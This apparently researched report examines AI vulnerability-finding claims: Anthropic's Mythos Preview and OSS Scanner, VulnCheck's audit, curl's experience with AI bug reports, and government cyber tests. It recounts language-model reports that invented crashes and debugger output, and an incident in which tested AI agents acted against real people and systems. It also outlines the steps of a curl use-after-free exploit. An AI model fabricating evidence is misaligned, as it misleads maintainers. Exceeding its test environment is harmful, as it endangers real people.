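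The flaws that Anthropic has named are the easiest part of the record to check. One is in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw. But the dashboard lists fewer than 100 of the 230 CVEs it counts by name, since most details stay private until a disclosure period ends. About two-fifths of those named are in wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. The named flaws establish that Claude can find serious vulnerabilities, but they cover only a narrow sample of the 680 projects that had received reports.

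On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave totals of 5,087 reports and 629 patches. It also reported that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical vulnerabilities from January 2027, instead of the usual 90. Outsiders could then check the details sooner, but maintainers would have less time to write a patch. The 18,000 issues in the headline were in Anthropic's own systems, so outsiders can't count them.

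### What the 94.2% covers

The firms judge each report before the maintainer sees it, so the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will probably not fix. Thumbline's overflow would count as a true positive even if its maintainers called it an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. The rate measures how often Claude described a real fault in the code, not how often it found a new flaw that the maintainer would consider a vulnerability.

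It also covers only 17% of the candidates, and the firms did not choose that 17% at random. Of the 1,900 findings reviewed by May, the model had rated roughly nine in ten as high or critical. Among all 23,019 candidates, the share with such ratings was about 27%, or 6,200, as implied by Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Echo, a software security company cited by Help Net Security, warned that the rate might describe only the best candidates.

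The precision of the rest could be higher or lower than 94.2%. It would be lower if serious findings come with better evidence, such as a working exploit. But a claim that a stranger can take over a server depends on more steps being right than a claim that a program can crash, so the model could be wrong more often about its most serious findings, and the precision of the rest would then be higher.

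Based on the review alone, the share of all candidates that are real could range from 15.8%, if all 31,590 unreviewed candidates are false, to 99%, if they are all real. Applying the review's 94.2% rate to the unreviewed candidates would add almost 29,800 vulnerabilities that no outside firm has examined.

Subtracting the May figures from the November ones shows that the firms reviewed 4,476 findings in between and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) valid. This is mildly encouraging, because the rate should have fallen if the firms had used up the best candidates in the spring. But newer models probably produced some of the later candidates, and the firms were still giving priority to serious ones. A random sample would be much better evidence. If the true rate is near 94%, a sample of 300 candidates would have a margin of error of about three percentage points and would take less than 5% as much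 reviewing as the firms have already done.

The firms reviewed about 27 findings a day between May and November. At that rate, they would need more than three years to review the existing backlog.

### VulnCheck's 217 fixes

Garrity of VulnCheck, who has audited these records since April, has given the harshest assessment of them. In November he compared 217 fixed vulnerabilities with the 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". His figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the entries.

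| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The 217 is an accurate count of the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, but it leaves out some flaws that maintainers have patched. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen, who runs a German site about AI, points out that "fixed" is a narrower status than "patched", and that the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The table supports this reading, because the entries marked fixed and those marked only as reported add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. About 412 patched flaws must therefore be among the 4,866 marked only as reported. Garrity's finding that only 15 fixes were added between September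 and November has the same weakness, because it counts changes of status rather than patches. Still, outsiders cannot tell from the status column which 412 entries have a patch, so for now they have to take most of the 629 on trust.

Garrity was also puzzled that the true-positive rate had risen while duplicates went from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic explains that it found many duplicates of its own findings among the reports it had sent and stopped counting them. This lowered its totals for all reports, acknowledged reports and reports sent without outside review. Anthropic does not list the total for reviewed reports among those lowered, so most of the duplicates were probably never in the sample behind the 94.2% rate, and any that were would have counted as valid.

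That explanation makes the rate look better but reflects badly on the unreviewed reports. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of them by early October but counted only 3,225 on 2 November. If most of the drop came from removing duplicates, about a third of the unreviewed reports described a flaw that Anthropic had also reported under another entry, and maintainers had to identify the duplicates themselves.

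Anthropic withdrew some of the 419 entries because it retracted the finding or the finding matched a known issue. It withdrew others because it edited the finding's text, which produced a new hash and so a new entry. The total is therefore not a count of mistakes either.

Critical coverage also contains errors in Anthropic's favour. Poireault describes the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, unique vulnerabilities, but more than 3,000 of them had gone to maintainers without outside review.

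VulnCheck also points out that the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic are only about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026, and that attackers had exploited just two of them. The small share is weak evidence against the model's ability, because the catalogue covers flaws found by everyone in all kinds of software, and Anthropic had reported only a small part of what it had found. The low number of exploited flaws is somewhat stronger evidence against the most alarming predictions, since VulnCheck's general rate of 1.4% would imply about six among 442. But many of the CVEs are recent, and Anthropic warned the maintainers privately, which should have reduced the number that attackers could use. One of the two exploited flaws was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

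Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps Garrity complained about. In June he noted that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw that let an attacker run code over the network without logging in. The November dashboard lists it. He also counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and objected that the policy's extensions made the real deadline hard to work out.

Neither the dashboard nor VulnCheck's audit covers most of what Glasswing's partners do. Cornelißen notes that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly, no entry appears in the ledger. In May, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported the company's claim that the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The earlier study of Glasswing found that firms with access disclosed more vulnerabilities, so the partners' work has left some public trace. Because of private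 fixes, 629 may understate the project's total benefit, but nobody outside can count those fixes, so they don't justify assuming a much larger benefit.

All three parties have an interest in the dispute. VulnCheck ended its post with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic sells a code scanner, Claude Security, and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos by citing how much the model can find. Cornelißen runs his own small AI bug search, which has reported 120 findings, 80% of them since fixed by maintainers, and he presents its slower, checked approach as the better one. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, so the case against VulnCheck's reading rests on the dashboard's definitions and Cornelißen's comparison. Garrity accepts that AI is an effective tool for finding vulnerabilities but disputes the size of the claims made at the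 launch.

### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic began offering maintainers a way to get findings without waiting for human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. At the time, Anthropic had just over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

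A core maintainer applies by submitting a project file with a contact address and instructions for building the software. Anthropic manually checks that the applicant maintains the project, then scans the code on machines cut off from the internet. Other AI agents check the findings, but no human does. The maintainer receives a bundle of reports by email, each with an explanation, a way to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a proposed patch. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed.

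Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity, which could prevent some of the disputes over threat models that no automatic validator can settle. Anthropic concedes that the reports may still get a project's security assumptions wrong or overstate severity.

The company tested an early version on 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testers judged 85 fit to send under the company's normal disclosure rules. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Precision is therefore 99% if duplicates count as correct, as they do in the dashboard's rate, and 88% if they do not. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) raises two fair objections to the test. The testers normally review findings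 for Anthropic, and they looked at no medium or low findings, which could make up most of a maintainer's workload.

He also objects to how the service divides the work and the risk. Its terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000, so volunteers take over quality control that the company cannot keep up with. In Anthropic's defence, nobody has to join, and a project can pause the reports or leave. Maintainers had also been asking for the raw findings before the service existed, and a report with a working exploit can be quick to confirm.

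Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports. Cornelißen concludes that it helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in the evenings stays in the slow queue, even if many other programs depend on it. Unreviewed reports also have no publication deadline. The usual 90 days start only if Anthropic later confirms the flaw by hand, so a report of a real vulnerability can sit unread in a maintainer's inbox without anyone following up.

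As more reports skip the outside firms under the service, the dashboard's true-positive rate will cover a shrinking share of what maintainers receive, and more of the evidence will come from the maintainers' own verdicts. Those verdicts are more independent, since Anthropic does not pay the maintainers, but they will come mainly from well-run projects whose code other people have already searched thoroughly. curl joined in late October and received 45 reports, none of which Anthropic's analysis had rated high or critical. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

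## What open-source maintainers report about AI bug reports

Curl's maintainers accepted five of the 45 OSS Scanner reports (11%) as vulnerabilities and agreed that another 36 described real bugs, bringing the total with real bugs to 41 (91%).

Maintainers complain both that bug reports written with AI are wrong and that they receive too many correct ones. Outsiders often confuse these complaints. Wrong reports are evidence that the senders and their tools can't find vulnerabilities, while a large number of correct reports is evidence that they can, and that attackers with the same tools can too. Daniel Stenberg of curl has published figures on both.

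### curl's figures since 2024

In 2024, curl's maintainers confirmed roughly 15% of the reports they received as vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog, puts the share for 2025 at about 5% as of early July, with about two reports arriving each week. Stenberg classed another 20% as "AI slop", confidently worded reports that a language model had written and that contained little or no truth.

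AI slop explains only a small part of that fall. Without it, the confirmed share would have been just over 6% instead of 5%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as bad but that nobody could attribute to AI, though he often suspected its use.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It explained in its policy that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system. The number of reports dropped sharply, but in *curl security moves again* (2026) Stenberg couldn't say whether ending the bounty or changing platforms was responsible. GitHub's system had no way to publish rejected reports or to label slop for statistics, so the project returned to HackerOne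 on 1 March, still without a bounty.

*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from April, put the volume of later reports at about twice the 2025 rate and the confirmed share at 15% to 16%. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Almost all of the reports showed signs of AI use. Ending payment may explain why the junk stopped, but it can't explain why more good reports arrived. Better models and tools are the more likely cause of that increase.

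By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In the first half of 2025, it received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them as vulnerabilities, or about one every ten weeks. At seven reports a week and a 15% confirmation rate, it would confirm about one a week. That rate is consistent with Stenberg's expectation that curl would reach 30 CVEs for the year before the end of June.

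AISLE (2026) counted 18 CVEs in curl's June release, a record at the time. The October release had 24, and another 19 were waiting for the December release as of Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December 2026. In May 2026 Stenberg had counted 188 CVEs in almost thirty years of curl, so the October release alone had more than three times the yearly average.

In *ignore the slop* (2026), published in October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically stopped in the spring. He said that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and that he no longer called them slop because they were typically accurate. The team did still ban a reporter over an invented report in August. His AI had "grossly misled" him, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 August 2026.

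The 5% low point of 2025 reflected the typical sender of reports rather than what AI could do. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. During part of that time, the curl team was still rejecting slop from people with chatbots, while people who had better tools and took more care were reporting real flaws in the same code.

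### An invented crash

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025). HTTP/3 is a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and a stream is one of several transfers that share a connection. The report claimed that a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. It rated the flaw high and offered a good deal of apparent evidence:

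- a patch that turned an existing test server into a hostile one, with a script to launch the attack
- a debugger session in which curl crashed inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`
- a processor register containing 4141414141414141, the code for eight letter As, which the hostile server had supposedly sent
- a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and advice on preventing it

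The register is a persuasive detail because security researchers often fill memory with As to show that they control it. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzed an unnamed report that matches this one. He concluded that "nothing in this report is real": the function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up.

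An expert might have been suspicious within a minute, because the finished HTTP/3 standard, unlike HTTP/2, has no dependencies between streams. Proving the report wrong takes longer. The function isn't in curl, but its name starts with "ngtcp2", the name of a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so someone has to search that library too. They then have to patch the test server, build curl with HTTP/3 and launch the attack. A single crash would confirm the report, but if nothing crashes, the reporter can still blame a different version, compiler or memory layout.

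The team can't reject a report on suspicion alone, because a mistaken rejection would leave a flaw in software with billions of installations. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work, often for several people.

If each report takes three hours of the team's time, the team spends 60 hours per confirmed vulnerability at a 5% confirmation rate and 20 hours at 15%. But if the number of reports rises from two to seven a week, the weekly load rises from six hours to 21, not counting the time needed to write patches or advisories. Stenberg adds that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. The better reports of 2026 therefore reduced the time curl's maintainers spent per discovery but greatly increased their weekly workload.

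Companies that scan their own code with AI also face much higher costs for reviewing the findings than for producing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would have cost $128,000.

### The Mythos scan of May 2026

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but never got access. Someone he does not name ran the scan instead and sent him the results on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

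After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one of the five vulnerabilities that the scan reported, and it was of low severity. The team judged three others to be false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and it classed the fifth as a plain bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and barely any of those were false.

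In a post titled *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was significantly better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But he limited this judgement to one codebase, conceded that the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, and called AI analysers in general far better than traditional ones. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, so he has a commercial reason to present it as secure, though he publishes its flaws more openly than most vendors do.

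The scan was a limited test of the model. Its notes describe a "hand-driven" review in which copies of the model read the source files and the main session checked each candidate flaw by rereading the code. The notes do not mention running curl to try to crash it, as Anthropic does in its own searches. The scan found no flaws in the most heavily used parts of curl, and its notes described finding any there as unlikely.

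Later discoveries give a rough idea of how much the scan missed. The June and October releases together contained 42 CVEs, and ten more were pending shortly before the September release. If half of those 52 flaws were already in the code in May, the scan found one of about 26, a recall of 4%. Its short list of findings was therefore little evidence of how safe curl was. Stenberg did not take the list as a sign that curl was safe, and he expected many more findings. The result is fair evidence that a single scan of this kind has low recall, but it doesn't show how much the model could find with more runs or a different method.

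### AISLE's reports and the serious flaw

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos "can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports within about a day. The maintainers accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities in time for the 2 September release. AISLE's Fort (2026) called the result "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

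As Fort points out, the comparison is stronger because Stenberg published the Mythos count of zero before AISLE's result existed, and curl's team decided which findings counted. But the systems did not have equal budgets or the same number of runs, and AISLE would have had little reason to advertise the comparison if it had also found nothing. The Mythos count also covers only what was left after curl had fixed that model's earlier findings. The six CVEs show that flaws remained in the code and that an AI-assisted team could find them within days, but not how much of the difference came from AISLE's software.

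Three weeks later, curl received a report of a much more serious flaw. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. This was before Anthropic opened the service to maintainers and more than a month before curl joined. The curl team confirmed the report within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six.

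The flaw is a use-after-free in the code for uploads over HTTP/2. An attack would go as follows:

1. A program uses curl to upload data to a hostile server.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. The program frees the memory that described the transfer, but curl keeps a pointer to it.
4. While shutting down, curl sends a request that reveals where things are in its memory, and downloads new data from the server into the freed space.
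5. curl follows an address stored there, which the server has just overwritten, and runs the attacker's code.

The report came with a software container in which anyone could reproduce the attack. In real use, an attacker would need an upload of about 135 KB, a particular pattern of memory use that differs between systems, and code that fits into about 23 bytes. A crash is the more likely result, so the team rated the flaw high instead of critical. It was only the third high-severity CVE that curl had published since 2021, and the first since October 2023, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

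The flaw was almost certainly already in the code on 24 August, when Mythos found nothing more, because curl's last release before Tong's report came out only nine days after that date. An empty list therefore shows only that one setup has stopped finding flaws. The code may still contain some, and the same company's tools may still be able to find them. The discovery also weakens "primarily marketing" as a general verdict on Anthropic's claims. It doesn't confirm the claims about Mythos itself, because Anthropic has not said which model OSS Scanner uses, and Stenberg only presumes that a model was involved. Nor is it public how much of the work Tong did by hand.

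AISLE found most of the other flaws in the October release and claims 18 of the 24. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published CVEs in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual has found. Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences" of working with it. Fort calls AISLE's system autonomous, but Stenberg also credits a team of skilled people who back up its findings. The 35 CVEs are therefore strong evidence of what experts can do with AI, but weaker evidence of what the system can do alone. Stenberg also has a reason to favor AISLE, because its staff write code for curl.

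### Forty-five reports from OSS Scanner

The reports from Anthropic's service reached curl in one email on 5 November. The scanner had rated one finding medium and 44 low, and listed another 23 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg published each of the 45 as a separate issue, so anyone can read the reports and the maintainers' verdicts.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
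| Plain bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

These verdicts help explain the 94.2% true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, which counts any real fault. By that standard, curl's rate would be about 91%, though with only 45 reports the true rate could be anywhere from 79% to 97%. The dashboard's rate is therefore consistent with curl's, even though curl's is only 11% by a stricter standard.

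A larger share of the scanner's reports described real problems than was usual for reports to curl, but a smaller share described confirmed vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of ordinary reports described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, a little under 60% described a real problem. Stenberg considered the scanner's reports high quality but said it was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

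The maintainers had also raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and now reject far-fetched cases they might once have accepted. If the old standard had counted just two of the 36 plain bugs as vulnerabilities, the confirmed share would have been 16%, the same as in April. A falling confirmation rate can therefore reflect stricter standards from tired maintainers as well as weaker reports.

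Other searches of curl had broadly similar results.

| Search | Issues reported | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, probably with OpenAI's models, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 by 2 September |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026 reported the Trail of Bits count while the team was still working through the list. The samples are too small to rank the tools, and the gap between AISLE's 21% and OSS Scanner's 11% could easily be due to chance. The maintainers' standard also changed between the two.

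The plain bugs still took work. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still waiting. Most of the bugs reported were ones no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Another 25 arrived in early December, all rated low.

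### Other projects

In April, Stenberg asked other maintainers whether they too were receiving more and better reports. People from 27 projects besides curl said yes, including Firefox, Python, Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and it gives no rates, but the responses make it unlikely that only curl saw the change.

As early as December 2024, Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, warned of bug reports that language models had apparently invented. They looked plausible enough that refuting them took significant time.

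By spring 2026, reports to the Linux kernel's private security list had risen over about two years from a few a week to several a day, according to Willy Tarreau, one of the developers who handle them. He said that most were now correct and that almost every day different people reported the same bug. This suggests that finding such bugs no longer takes rare skill.

In autumn 2025 the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a widely used video library, argued publicly with Google over a flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent had found in the code for a 1990s computer game's video format. The flaw was real, and they fixed it, but they called the report "CVE slop" and said that a company of Google's size should send patches or money along with its findings. Their complaint was about who does the work and whether anyone still needs that code to be safe, not about the report's accuracy.

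Some maintainers report good experiences. Fort quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, on AISLE's work there: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow". AISLE chose the quotation, but Kroah-Hartman had posted it publicly.

How a company describes its findings can matter as much to maintainers as how many it sends. In September AISLE gave curl a list of 160 problems that it said were not vulnerabilities, many with patches attached. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September 2026, the maintainers agreed that most were genuine bugs and fixed them in whatever order they liked. AISLE sent more than twice as many findings as OSS Scanner did in November, but nobody had to investigate each one as a possible emergency.

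### What projects have tried

Most of the early remedies aimed at false reports, and they do little about a surplus of true ones.

| Remedy | Effect on false reports | Effect on too many correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ending payment | Removes one reason to invent flaws | Little; curl's volume passed its old level within months |
| Banning senders | Stops repeat offenders | None |
| Asking about AI use | Shows which reports need more suspicion | None once every report involves AI |
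| Requiring a working proof | Exposes invented crashes | Speeds up checking, but may also encourage more reports |
| Handling minor flaws in public | Lets outsiders help reject them | Spreads the work, but informs attackers |
| Refusing all reports for a time | Stops them | Stops them, and delays fixes |

In May 2025 curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop. The question was useful while AI use was a sign of a bad report. By October 2026 all of the reports involved AI, including the best ones, so a rule against AI would have rejected even the report of the high-severity flaw. Stenberg tells people who want him to ignore AI reports that doing so would leave curl's users exposed to real vulnerabilities.

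A proof helps only if the maintainer can run it. The invented HTTP/3 report contained a script, a debugger session and a crash, all in text, while the September report from Anthropic came with a container that reproduced the attack. Such proofs used to be hard to produce, but Stenberg writes that they now take "just a prompt or two". Requiring one is therefore fair to honest reporters. But a proof can't show that a fault matters. Many recent reports to curl describe combinations of options that no real program would use, or failures so obvious that any developer would notice them at once.

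The most drastic measure was to refuse all vulnerability reports for a time, as curl did in July 2026. Several other projects took similar breaks. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that one person emailed Stenberg anyway, that no emergency arose, and that the maintainers came back rested. Stenberg had feared a flood of saved-up reports in August, but in his mid-August newsletter he called the volume "rather low". The break also had a less visible drawback, because anyone who found a serious flaw in July could not report it to curl, and an attacker who found the same flaw had an extra month to use it.

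By late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time to use minor flaws, but it also lets outsiders help assess reports and check fixes before a release. He thinks researchers are very unlikely to post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because they almost never understate the severity of what they find.

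The curl team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system allows appeals, so if curl refused to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another body would assign one. The maintainers raised their standard instead, which gives them more control over how many vulnerabilities are counted at a time when they badly want that number to be lower.

The public process provides a check on that. A maintainer labels each report as under assessment, and later as low, medium or no vulnerability. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) invites anyone who disagrees to argue for a different verdict, and the team will reconsider if convinced. Outsiders can read the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones, which they can't do for most of Anthropic's findings. But they have to do more of the counting themselves, because most reports no longer go through HackerOne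 and Stenberg finds it harder to keep a total.

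## Independent tests and replications of vendor claims

curl's maintainers could judge the reports they received, but they never ran Mythos Preview themselves, so they couldn't measure how often it succeeds. Other checkers have had more access to the models, less of a stake in the result, or both.

| Checker | Stake in the result | Access | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Sells neither models nor scanners, but needs the developer's cooperation | The model itself, sometimes before release and without safeguards | How often a model succeeds at set tasks, and which of two models does better |
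| Maker of the affected software | Prefers few and minor flaws, but may be the vendor's partner | The code, the reports and sometimes the model | Whether a flaw is real, and how serious it is |
| Rival security company | Sells an alternative | Published flaws and generally available models | Whether other models can repeat a published result |

### Government tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model had solved a task at that level before April 2025.

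AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten runs with 100 million tokens per run. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was an improvement, though the size of the improvement depends on the task. Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own Firefox test, and got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on a long attack. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not check Anthropic's count of zero-days.

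Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview on these tests. It scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That gap is too small to rank the models, since AISI's own two figures for Mythos Preview (73% and 68.6%) differ by more. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows both models averaging about 22 steps on The Last Ones.

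AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three, though that increase could be due to chance. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control network that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten runs. The April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower was therefore out of date about a month later, although the model's name had not changed.

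### Zero Energy and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI next built Zero Energy, a test network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

| Model | Network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
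| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in an earlier report) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

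*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) opened with the best of 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was faster and cheaper, but both models always pass this test, so it can't show whether the newer one also succeeds more often.

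Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. But they had no internet access, and AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

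OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- by finding zero-days in many hardened real-world systems and writing working exploits for them without human help
- by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal

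AISI said its results support the rating, mainly because they show the ability to plan and carry out a whole attack. The setup mistake weakens this evidence somewhat, because a whole attack includes breaking in. AISI plans to test break-ins and movement inside the network separately.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a separate outside check on the model's ability to find and exploit zero-days. It reports that the model found and exploited several in widely used software and mobile systems, none of which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified. Irregular is withholding the technical details because some of the flaws may still be unpatched, so nobody else can yet judge whether the "several" it reports matches the "many" OpenAI claims.

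Government testing has gaps too. AISI has not yet run any other company's models on Zero Energy. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents used their internet access to act against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), most testing could resume only around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access. These controls make the tests safer, but they also give the tested model less internet access than a real attacker's model would have.

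### Mozilla's count of Firefox flaws

Mozilla has to write and ship a fix for every flaw it accepts in Firefox, so it has good reason to judge them accurately. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 security bugs that Mozilla had found with the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

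At the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed only that it had found "some" serious vulnerabilities in each major browser. This far understated the number in Firefox. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, more than in all of 2025, and Mythos Preview found a little over 300 of them.

The high ratings need more careful interpretation because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check them. It rates a flaw high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and the crash shows signs of a dangerous memory error, such as a use-after-free. It assumes that any such flaw could be exploited with enough effort.

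One flaw is also rarely enough to take over Firefox, which runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges. The 180 flaws therefore can't each be counted as a way to hack a Firefox user. Several of the 12 reports that Mozilla made public describe escapes from the sandbox. These escapes require the attacker to have already taken over the sandboxed process, which Mozilla simulated by letting the model alter Firefox's code there.

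Counting CVEs, as VulnCheck did in its audits, would have missed almost all of the bugs Mozilla found internally, because Mozilla groups them under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVEs cover 316 bugs.

An earlier search of nearly 6,000 Firefox files with Opus 4.6 had produced 112 reports, of which 22 were security bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The rise from 22 to 271 does not reflect the new model alone. Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own system for running models, testing their findings and removing duplicates, and it credits both that system and better models. Opus 4.6 had also found many previously unknown flaws when run in that system.

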